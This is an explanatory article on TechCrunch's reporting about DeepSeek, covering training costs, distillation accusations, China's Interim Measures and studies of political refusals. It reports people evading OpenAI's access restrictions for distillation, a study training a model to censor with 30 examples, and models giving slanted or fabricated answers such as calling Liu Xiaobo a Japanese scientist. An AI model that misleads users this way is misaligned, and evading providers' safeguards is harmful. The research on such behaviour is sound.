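# Kyle Wiggers's reporting on DeepSeek, Chinese AI models and state censorship

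## The articles, DeepSeek and China's rules for AI models

Kyle Wiggers covered artificial intelligence for the technology news site TechCrunch from March 2022 to June 2025. In his last six months there, the site published several articles on DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose language models (programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) rivalled the best American ones at a reported fraction of the cost. The articles covered the cost of training the models, whether DeepSeek had trained them on the output of rivals' models, and how far DeepSeek's models withhold or slant political answers to suit the Chinese government.

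### Wiggers and the articles

Wiggers joined TechCrunch from VentureBeat, another technology news site, where he was a senior staff writer on AI. Roush (2022), in *Wiggers departs VentureBeat for TechCrunch*, gave Wiggers's first day as 28 March 2022. Earlier, Wiggers had worked as a search-engine editor at the parenting site Fatherly and written for Digital Trends and several Android enthusiast sites. At TechCrunch he was first a senior reporter covering enterprise technology. On 13 March 2025, Roush (2025), in *Wiggers named AI editor at TechCrunch*, reported that Wiggers had been promoted to AI editor. He held the post for about three months. On 6 June, Roush (2025), in *AI editor Wiggers leaving TechCrunch*, reported that Wiggers would leave the following week for a communications job.

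The promotion falls in the middle of the DeepSeek coverage. Seven articles matter most:

| Date | Subject | What the article mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | Release of DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek's own figures |
| 27 December 2024 | V3 calling itself ChatGPT | The model's replies to prompts |
| January 2025 | Release of DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek's own figures |
| 20 March 2025 | Answers on China that differ by language | A test by an outside developer |
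| April 2025 | SpeechMap, a public project on how models handle controversial speech | The same developer's project |
| 29 May 2025 | Heavier censorship in the updated R1 | An outside test |
| 3 June 2025 | Possible use of Google's Gemini to train the updated R1 | Outside developers' comparisons of wording |

TechCrunch also covered a preview of DeepSeek's R1 in November 2024, and on 3 February 2025 Wiggers published a list of the countries and agencies that had banned the company's products. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which writes briefings for the US Congress, cites a TechCrunch article of 13 March on OpenAI's call for bans on Chinese models.

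The February list carries Wiggers's name, but the second-hand accounts of the seven articles in the table don't confirm who wrote them. Best of AI's *DeepSeek's new AI model appears to be one of the best 'open'* (2024) and *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* (2025) are automated summaries that give a headline and a date but no author. Landes, in *Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek Challenges Industry Giants with Powerful New Open-Source Model*, credits TechCrunch as a publication. All seven articles fall within Wiggers's beat, so he probably wrote them, but that doesn't confirm the byline of any single article.

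Some of these stories also lost their hedges in retelling. TechCrunch's 3 June headline said DeepSeek "may have used" Gemini, according to The National CIO Review's *Suspicions Rise as New DeepSeek Model Mimics Google’s Gemini*. Mezha's headline, *Chinese DeepSeek again used someone else's model to train its own*, stated this as fact, though the article's first sentence again said "may have".

### DeepSeek and its models

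Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund he had co-founded, funded its early work. Liang began buying Nvidia chips in bulk in 2021, reportedly including 10,000 A100s before the United States restricted their sale to China. DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025, when its free chatbot overtook ChatGPT in Apple's US app store and Nvidia lost about a sixth of its market value in a day. The company has since released several generations of models, including V4 in April 2026 and V4.1-Flash that September, so the models discussed in these articles are now old.

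DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. Neowin reported that it has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. V3 uses only 37 billion of them for any one token (a word or a piece of one). Best of AI's summary of the TechCrunch article gives the total as 685 billion. Both counts are right, because DeepSeek's published files include an extra module of 14 billion parameters for predicting further tokens ahead. DeepSeek said training cost about $5.6 million, but the meaning of that figure is disputed.

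Training data is the text a model learns from, which for V3 was 14.8 trillion tokens. In the first and longest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and each wrong prediction shifts its parameters slightly. Later stages use much smaller datasets, such as example answers to imitate and scores that reward good replies. Political slant can enter during the first stage or the later ones. Chinese web text has already passed the country's censors, so a model trained on it will tend to reproduce the official version of events by default. A company can also train a model to refuse certain questions, and to a user the effects of the two can look much alike.

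V3 and R1 are both open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. News reports often call them "open source", as Landes's headline does. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) explains more precisely that DeepSeek released the weights and shared more detail about training than companies usually do, but kept the training data private. Outsiders can therefore test the exact model DeepSeek released on their own machines and repeat the test years later. They cannot look up which texts the model learned from, so the argument over whether it was trained on rivals' outputs has had to rely on indirect signs.

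DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which takes longer and helps most with mathematics and code. On LiveCodeBench, a regularly refreshed set of programming problems, R1 solved 65.9 percent and OpenAI's o1 solved 63.4 percent, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. OpenAI hid o1's intermediate steps from users, whereas DeepSeek let them read R1's in full. The last two articles in the table are about R1-0528, an updated version that DeepSeek released in May 2025.

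Inquirer's *DeepSeek unveils one of the first AI models to rival OpenAI’s o1*, which drew on TechCrunch to report on the November preview, described a reasoning model as one that "fact-checks itself". That description is generous, because the extra steps give the model a chance to catch its own mistakes but don't check its answers against an outside source. Inquirer also repeated TechCrunch's description of AIME, one of the benchmarks in the story, as a test that uses other AI models to evaluate performance. AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students in which every answer is a whole number, so marking it doesn't require an AI judge. The error is small, but who or what did the marking matters a good deal in the later articles on censorship.

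Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains the other model to produce similar replies. DeepSeek openly used the method to pass R1's abilities on to smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. In DeepSeek's own tests, one of the Qwen versions beat OpenAI's o1-mini on every benchmark tried. Distillation is disputed when the stronger model belongs to a competitor whose terms forbid the practice, as OpenAI's do.

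That kind of distillation is hard for outsiders to prove. Nolan (2025) pointed out in *Fortune* that o1's visible step-by-step answers might have been enough to train a rival even though its full reasoning stayed hidden, and that OpenAI would struggle to show exactly what DeepSeek had done without access to DeepSeek's internal data. The National CIO Review noted that models can also come to sound alike without deliberate copying, because people post chatbot replies all over the web and developers collect web text in bulk. V3's tendency to call itself ChatGPT is consistent with either explanation.

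### The Interim Measures

China's main rules for public chatbots are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued them in July 2023 with six other bodies, including the ministries of public security, education, and science and technology. They came into force on 15 August. The Measures bind companies, but they are departmental rules rather than a statute from the legislature, although News Minimalist's *AI responses on China vary by language used*, a short summary of the March article, calls them a law.

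Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* contains the political duty. In ETO AGORA's English translation, its first item requires those who provide or use these services to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve values from prosperity to friendship. The same item bans content that incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and false information. The article's other items, on discrimination, intellectual property, personal rights and accuracy, would be familiar in many countries.

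Article 4 does not list forbidden questions. The regulator decides whether a factual account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings "harms the nation's image", and a company that guesses wrong bears the consequences. Companies therefore have a reason to refuse more than the text requires.

Article 17 requires a company whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise the public to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice this covers any general chatbot, and companies complete the process before a public launch. Once the service is running, Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training, and report the matter. Article 19 requires providers to cooperate with inspections and to explain where their training data came from, how much of it there is and how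 they labelled it. Because the Cyberspace Administration holds the company responsible, it can leave control of the model's answers to the company's engineers.

Developers can censor a chatbot with a filter that blocks questions or deletes replies from the screen, or by training the model itself. Downloading the weights avoids the filter but not the effects of training. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* cites examples of both from users of X. In one, the chatbot refused to answer a question about 4 June 1989. In the other, a user ran DeepSeek locally, without the company's servers, and the model still changed the subject and repeated propaganda lines. Two examples don't show how common this is, but the second shows that removing the filter doesn't always remove the censorship. The organisation adds that people in China, who may use only approved domestic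 AI, cannot avoid the problem.

Article 2 of the Measures confines them to services for the public in mainland China and exempts research and development that never reaches that public. An American company that hosts R1 for American customers therefore falls outside them, even though it hosts the same parameters as a host in China would. Rules about what a model may say on China also affected its answers about other countries. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, an experiment from CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, found that several Chinese models recited China's official positions when asked about human rights, opposition or ethnic minorities in another country, sometimes without mentioning that country at all. On politically sensitive topics, DeepSeek did this in about one answer in four, and Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in about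 one in three.

### What the articles' evidence can show

Some of the reporting passes on companies' own statements, such as DeepSeek's benchmark scores and training cost. These statements show what a company is willing to claim publicly, but they are weak evidence of anything only the company can inspect. The Congressional Research Service noted that DeepSeek's technical paper attributes the low cost to "engineering optimizations" without explaining them precisely, and Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* treats the cost figure as the company's own assertion. OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek used distillation calls for the same caution. OpenAI can see its own customer logs, but it also has an interest in holding back a competitor.

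A reporter can instead type questions into a chatbot and record the replies. This shows that the model gave a certain reply at least once, to that wording, through that app, on that day. One reply is enough to prove some claims, such as that V3 can introduce itself as ChatGPT. It isn't enough to show how often V3 does so, because language models choose among likely continuations partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time.

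Refusal rates come from test sets, which are fixed lists of questions that an outsider puts to one or more models. They can show how often a model refuses (declines to answer, or gives a fixed official statement instead) and how it compares with another model or with itself in a second language. News Minimalist reports that DeepSeek's model refuses 85% of questions on controversial topics, but that percentage covers only a list of questions chosen for their sensitivity, not all political questions. *Developer creates test to “assess freedom of speech” in AI chatbots*, published by dev.ua, reports that xlr8harder, the pseudonymous developer behind SpeechMap, told TechCrunch that the project uses AI models to judge other models' replies. If a judge model mistakes a vague answer for a refusal, or the reverse, the score includes that error.

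## Company statements and model outputs: training cost and distillation

### The $5.6 million figure

The training cost that news reports gave for V3 came from DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024). DeepSeek calculated the figure from chip use, not actual bills. It multiplied the number of GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) by $2, its assumed hourly price for renting an Nvidia H800. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to stay within American export limits.

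| Stage of training | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token in 14.8 trillion tokens of text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Later training on example answers and rewards | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek's training figures are consistent with each other, but this proves little because the company supplied all of them. At the reported rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, training on 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2,664,000 GPU-hours, or about 54 days on the company's cluster of 2,048 chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubted the figures.

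The same paper compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or slightly lower ability. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours to train Llama, eleven times as many, on the better H100 chips. Most of the gap follows from the design of the two models. V3 is a "mixture of experts", in which most layers contain 256 small sub-networks and each token passes through only eight of them, plus one that every token shares. V3 therefore uses 37 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion, which is also eleven times as many. The two companies trained on similar amounts of text.

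*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to estimate computation from a model's size and the amount of training text. For V3, this outside check gives about 2.5 million GPU-hours, within about a tenth of DeepSeek's count. The estimated cost is only $2.9 million because the paper assumes cheaper computing. DeepSeek's count of hours is therefore plausible, but the dollar figure depends heavily on the assumed price of computing.

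DeepSeek said the figure covers "only the official training" and leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one component to measure what it contributes. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes four such experiments on models of about 229 billion parameters, each trained on more than half a trillion tokens. Measured roughly, by multiplying active parameters by tokens, the four together took 8 or 9 percent as much computation as V3's main training stage. This estimate includes only the large trials that DeepSeek chose to publish.

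The calculation also excludes salaries and the cost of gathering data. A rental price spreads the cost of a chip over its working life, whereas a company that owns its cluster has to buy all of it up front. Someone with $5.6 million could perhaps have rented enough chips to repeat the final run, but only after learning from DeepSeek's research what to run. The low figure does not mean that DeepSeek was short of money. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the problem, but bans on chip shipments were.

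The cost of training R1 was published separately, in September 2025, when a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper appeared in *Nature* with supplementary material that put it at $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of *Nature*'s news story, states under its headline that a start-up made the model "for $300,000", but the article goes on to explain that the $294,000 came on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. The unrounded published figures for the two models add up to about $5.9 million, which leaves out the same kinds of cost.

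Comparisons with American models need similar care. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, puts the cost of training GPT-4 at $50 million to $100 million, and Neowin used the top of that range. GPT-4 dates from early 2023, so the comparison is also between older and newer chips and methods.

### How good the models were

The low cost drew attention because DeepSeek also claimed that V3 performed about as well as the leading closed models. The company's own results support a narrower claim, that V3 was ahead of them in some subjects and behind in others.

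| Test | V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 88.5 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| Short factual questions in English (SimpleQA) | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 |
| Short factual questions in Chinese (Chinese SimpleQA) | 64.8 | 59.3 | 51.3 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 90.2 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| Repairing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
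| Programming exercises in several languages (Aider Polyglot) | 49.6 | 16.0 | 45.3 |

V3 was far ahead in mathematics but behind on English facts. DeepSeek said it lagged on English facts because more of the training had gone to Chinese knowledge.

DeepSeek ran these tests itself, but an outsider repeated at least one of them. Willison, in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*, reported that Paul Gauthier had run a preview of V3 on the Aider exercises and got 48.4 percent, second only to OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek's own score was 1.2 points higher. DeepSeek's results on open-ended conversation are weaker evidence because GPT-4 Turbo judged them. DeepSeek also reports one of those win rates slightly inconsistently, as "over 86%" in the text and 85.5 in the table.

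*LLMs4All* repeats the claim that R1's reasoning was on a par with o1's. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, and colleagues tested R1 on ScienceAgentBench, a set of tasks in analysing and plotting scientific data. Sun told Scientific American that R1 wasn't the most accurate model there but was among the best for its price. *Next-Level DeepSeek-R1* reports that the May 2025 update, R1-0528, beat the first R1 and came close to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

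DeepSeek disclosed that part of V3's strength in mathematics came from distillation. The teacher was DeepSeek's own internal R1 model, earlier than the public release, which wrote worked solutions for V3 to learn from. To measure the effect, DeepSeek tried the method on an older model, V2.5. Its score rose from 74.6 to 83.2 percent on MATH-500 and from 31.1 to 37.4 percent on LiveCodeBench, and its answers to the mathematics problems became about twice as long. Because a late, inexpensive stage of training can produce gains of that size, it matters whether DeepSeek also used a competitor's model as a teacher.

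### V3 and ChatGPT

TechCrunch reported on 27 December 2024 that V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, and Neowin described users noticing the same thing. A later TechRadar article, *DeepSeek just insisted it's ChatGPT*, describes how its writer asked DeepSeek's chatbot whether it was smarter than Gemini. After 19 seconds of reasoning, the chatbot gave a long answer in which it called itself ChatGPT several times. The writer thought this answer could be a "smoking gun". When a colleague then asked the chatbot directly whether it was ChatGPT, it said it was not and gave its name as DeepSeek-V3.

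A language model's statement about its identity is weak evidence of where its training text came from. The model has no record of those sources, and it produces its name the way it produces any other words. Developers usually train a model on a few direct questions about its identity, which may be why the model answered the direct question correctly. A question about Gemini is less like those examples, so the model may give whatever name AI assistants in its training text tended to use for themselves.

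DeepSeek may have put ChatGPT's answers into its training data on purpose or collected them from the web by accident, and either would lead the model to call itself ChatGPT. A company copying on purpose would also have good reason to delete the name from its data first, so the absence of this mistake doesn't rule out deliberate copying.

DeepSeek's description of its data doesn't settle the matter either. The company called the 14.8 trillion tokens "high-quality and diverse" and gave few details beyond an increase in mathematics, code and languages other than English and Chinese. It was more specific about the 1.5 million example answers used in the later stage. The internal R1 model supplied the reasoning examples. V2.5 wrote the rest, including creative writing and simple question answering, and human annotators checked them. DeepSeek mentioned no outside model. But if V2.5 had been trained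 on ChatGPT's answers, by either route, it could have passed the behavior on to V3.

### R1-0528 and Gemini

The TechCrunch article of 3 June 2025 drew on a comparison of models' wording by Sam Paech, a developer, who found that R1-0528 favoured words and expressions that Gemini 2.5 Pro also favours. According to iAfrica, Paech suggested in a post on X that DeepSeek had switched from training data generated by OpenAI's models to data generated by Gemini. The developer behind SpeechMap added that R1-0528's reasoning traces (its written-out steps) read like Gemini's.

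A model's word preferences are better evidence of copying than the name it gives itself, because they run through everything it writes and are much harder to remove from copied data than the word "ChatGPT". Still, likeness alone doesn't show who copied whom, or whether anyone did, since two companies may train on overlapping web text or reward the same style of answer. Some of the resemblance between reasoning traces could also have come from R1's traces spreading through the web, because anyone could read them in full from January 2025, two months before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

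If the first R1 wrote like OpenAI's models and the update wrote like Gemini, the web text that went into V3 in 2024 is unlikely to explain the change, since both versions of R1 were built on V3. Something in the later training probably changed. Possible causes include training on Gemini's outputs and a new method of rewarding answers. Choosing between them would require knowing how often models that weren't trained on each other's outputs score as close to each other as the updated R1 and Gemini did.

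### Accusations and replies

OpenAI can search its own customer logs for evidence, which Paech couldn't do. Soon after R1's release in January 2025, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained data without permission, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had linked DeepSeek to distillation. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said on Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Neither OpenAI nor Sacks made their evidence public at the time.

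DeepSeek's fullest reply came during *Nature*'s review of the R1 paper. The company's researchers told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from the web, so it would have taken in any AI-written text already there. Because the denial covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, it leaves open whether V3 or R1 was trained on other kinds of answers, or on answers from other companies' models.

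Still, DeepSeek had published a method that doesn't need a teacher. The company gave the model problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for getting them right, without showing it worked solutions. For each problem the model writes a group of attempts, and each attempt gets a score for how far it beats the rest of the group:

score = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

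Suppose the model makes four attempts, and only one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct attempt scores about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. Training then makes the correct attempt's steps more likely and the others' less likely. Over many problems, the model comes to use methods that lead to right answers, such as checking its work.

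Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, told Scientific American that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the recipe suggested it was good enough without OpenAI's examples. He couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek had used none. Sun found the denial as convincing as any publication could make it. The replications are stronger evidence than the denial because they don't depend on trusting DeepSeek, but they don't establish whether it used OpenAI's examples.

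American companies made more specific claims in February 2026. In a 12 February memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work. OpenAI said that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had tried to get around its restrictions and hide where their requests came from. The memo concerned DeepSeek's next generation of models, so it adds little about how the company trained V3 and R1.

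Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with its model Claude to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts to specific researchers at the company, using network addresses and data attached to the requests. Some prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. Others had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, which would give DeepSeek rewards for training its own models. A third group asked for "censorship-safe" versions of questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted these to teach its own models to steer conversations away from forbidden subjects.

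The number of exchanges is much smaller than the 3.4 million that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and the 13 million it attributed to MiniMax, another Chinese developer. But it is about a tenth of the number of example answers in V3's later training, so it could have mattered there. Anthropic gave no dates for DeepSeek's activity and described its evidence without publishing the underlying records. It also had a policy interest, since it used the same post to argue for export controls on chips. The number of requests alone would prove little, because DeepSeek openly sent test questions to Claude and GPT-4o for its benchmark tables. Anthropic's case depends on the content of the prompts and on coordination between accounts, which ordinary testing would not explain as easily.

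The American government then made the same accusation. In a White House memo in April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that distillation lets foreign companies release products that seem to match American ones on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, as ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek and five other companies, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies believed that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

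The advisory also calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the "true cost" of data obtained through distillation. DeepSeek had said the figure covered only the official training run, so the complaint applies better to people who quoted it as the price of building V3. The agencies did not estimate the missing cost, which could mean the fees for using the American models or the far larger sums American companies spent developing them.

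The agencies' list of the models that DeepSeek distilled for V3 and R1 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Both came out after the "mid-2025" at which the agencies end the period, and too late to have helped train the V3 of December 2024 or the R1 of January 2025. DeepSeek kept both names for later versions, so the agencies may have meant those. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are also on the list, are old enough to have contributed to the originals. The list also includes a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fits Paech's suggestion about R1-0528, though the agencies don't tie any model on the list to a particular DeepSeek version.

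China rejected the advisory the next day. Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, that the foreign ministry told the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears". Chen and Li (2026) reported for the state-run *Global Times*, in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, that a commerce ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. The American agencies and Anthropic agree that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to taking a competitor's outputs at scale, against its terms of use. The spokesperson's point that the technique is common doesn't address that objection.

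Chinese officials had made a similar defence in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, they told American officials that distillation was standard practice and that they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no firm commitments. An American official gave this account to Reuters, whose investigation AsiaOne carried in November as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found researchers openly describing distillation. One team, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

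How much of China's progress distillation explains is still in dispute. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. For V3, the evidence on cost favours the second view. Its main training stage took 96 percent of the GPU-hours, and the saving over Llama comes mostly from a design visible in the published files. DeepSeek's experiment with V2.5 suggests that distillation could have contributed more to the quality of V3's answers than to its low cost.

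## Counting refusals on political questions

### The 85 percent figure

According to dev.ua, TechCrunch's article of 29 May 2025 cited a finding that the original R1 refused 85 percent of questions on subjects the Chinese government considers controversial. The number came from Promptfoo, a company that makes software for testing language models. Webster, who co-founded Promptfoo, described the test in *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek* soon after R1's release. Promptfoo wrote some seed questions and used software to generate more. The finished list had 1,360 prompts, about 20 on each topic, and covered topics such as Taiwanese independence, the Cultural Revolution and Xi Jinping. R1 refused 1,156 of them, or exactly 85 percent.

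Webster had set out to collect prompts that R1 was likely to refuse, so a high refusal rate was to be expected. Webster thought most of the prompts R1 did answer were not specific enough to China. The same model would have had a higher refusal rate on prompts more specific to China and a lower one on a broader list.

Many of the prompts ask for help with activism rather than for facts. One example asks how to get around local media restrictions and broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei. Models from any country may refuse such a request. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) gave the 1,156 prompts to OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which refused around 83 percent of them. Those refusals alone amount to about 70 percent of Promptfoo's full list. Webster's post gave no figure for any other model, so readers had nothing to compare the 85 percent with.

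R1 was still heavily censored. It answered the Taipei prompt with a long statement that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times, rather than a safety warning. Naseh and colleagues also compiled 96 sensitive topics, mostly from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, and had GPT-4.1 write 30 questions on each. R1 refused all 30 questions on 66 of the topics, and more than 90 percent of them on 86 topics. It refused a smaller share, two-thirds, of the questions about the Great Leap Forward.

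Promptfoo's software counted a refusal whenever R1's written reasoning was missing, because Webster had noticed that R1 skipped it when giving a stock political reply. This method needs no human or AI judge, and Naseh and colleagues saw the same pattern in R1's censored replies. But it counts a reply as an answer if the model reasons first and then refuses or gives a slanted account. It also counts an accurate reply as a refusal if the model skips the reasoning.

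Promptfoo did not test R1-0528, which came out about four months after its post, though some later coverage attached the 85 percent figure to that model. The claim that the update was more heavily censored rests on a separate test by SpeechMap. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) describes that test's 50 questions on China.

### Factual questions in Chinese

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, February 2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. The questions came from three records of what the Chinese government suppresses or dislikes: events censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Using existing records left the researchers less room to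 pick questions that would produce a striking result.

The researchers asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, in random order, although they could not complete all 100 with Baidu's Ernie Bot. That makes up to 14,500 replies per model, enough to average out chance variation between replies.

| Model | Refused when asked in Chinese | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
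| DeepSeek | about 36% | about 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 8% |
| American models | 0 to 2.8% | 6% to 10% (GPT models only) |

Pan and Xu identify the model they tested only as "DeepSeek", so the 36 percent figure cannot be attributed specifically to R1. They identified refusals by the length of the response and by stock phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot". This method agreed with human and AI judgements more than 90 percent of the time.

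A reply is "completely inaccurate" if it leaves out the key parts of the correct answer. A reply about Gao Yu, for example, has to say that she is a journalist who was arrested. Some of the Chinese models' replies disputed the question, including one that said there was no official information that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist. Others left out the main point, including one that described internet control in China without mentioning the Great Firewall. One model made up an answer, describing Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

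Ignorance accounts for some of these errors, since the GPT models made them too, but DeepSeek's rate was more than twice theirs. DeepSeek also refused much less often than BaiChuan but gave far more wrong answers, so ranking the models by refusals alone would make DeepSeek look better than it should. Wrong answers are harder for users to notice than refusals, because someone who has never heard of Liu Xiaobo may believe the story about the Japanese scientist.

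Chinese models might refuse more often because they are weaker or because their developers are more cautious in general. To check this, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions from their set of 145. These left out dissidents and crackdowns and covered subjects that users can look up on Baidu, China's censored search engine. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions, and general weakness or caution would not explain that difference.

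The check can't rule out an effect of the training text, since a model trained on China's censored web would also do worst on the most sensitive questions. The researchers therefore also asked the questions in English. The models refused more often in Chinese, as one would expect if Chinese text were part of the cause. But the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than that between Chinese and American models, so the language of the training text is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

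Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM based on a release from before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. It refused far less than the three later Chinese models, which is another hint that the rules increased refusals. But it is only one model, and it came out of a university, which could also explain the difference.

Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational and does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. Desmarais's report for Euronews includes a milder form of this warning near the end, but its headline, *China's AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds*, presents the censorship as fact.

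### Why 85 percent and 36 percent can both be right

Promptfoo used different questions and languages from Pan and Xu, and may have tested different DeepSeek models. The mix of questions alone can change a refusal rate substantially. A model that refuses 95 percent of provocative prompts and 10 percent of mild ones would refuse 86.5 percent of a list that is nine-tenths provocative, but only 35.5 percent of one that is three-tenths provocative.

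The two counting rules also define refusals differently. Naseh and colleagues sorted R1's censored replies into patriotic statements and explicit refusals, and found that 97.3 percent were patriotic statements. Promptfoo's rule counts these as refusals because they come without reasoning. Pan and Xu's rule would miss most of them because they tend to be long and contain no apology. DeepSeek's 36 percent therefore leaves out some replies of the kind Promptfoo counted, though these could still appear among the inaccurate answers.

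The refusal rate also depends on the form of the request. When Naseh and colleagues asked R1 to summarise or translate censored Chinese articles, they saw no censorship, so a test made up only of those tasks would have given R1 a refusal rate of zero.

### Trained refusals and added filters

In January 2025, Fortune (2025) asked DeepSeek's chatbot about Tiananmen Square. The chatbot began to type out an account of the massacre, then deleted it and suggested another topic. Something outside the model evidently removed the text, since the model itself had started to answer.

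Naseh and colleagues tried to measure the censorship trained into R1 itself. They collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, removed any that one of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept the 10,030 that R1 refused. R1's refusal rate on this list is 100 percent by design, so the list is useful only for comparing R1 with other models or with itself in other conditions. R1 gave censored replies 99.6 percent of the time when the questions were translated into Chinese, compared with 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi.

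V3 censored only 13.4 percent of the same prompts. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the researchers chose the prompts based on R1's refusals, not V3's. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that much of R1's censorship came from the training DeepSeek added to V3 rather than the web text both models learned from.

The smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 censored at most 0.3 percent of the prompts. Some of them can run on a home computer, unlike R1 itself. If a user downloads one and it answers questions about Tiananmen freely, that is little evidence of how R1 would answer them.

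Training a model to refuse takes very little data. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 censored replies about Taiwan. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores barely fell. It also began to censor sensitive subjects that the 30 replies had not covered, which may help explain why Chinese models sometimes refuse harmless questions. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, for example, it declined, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

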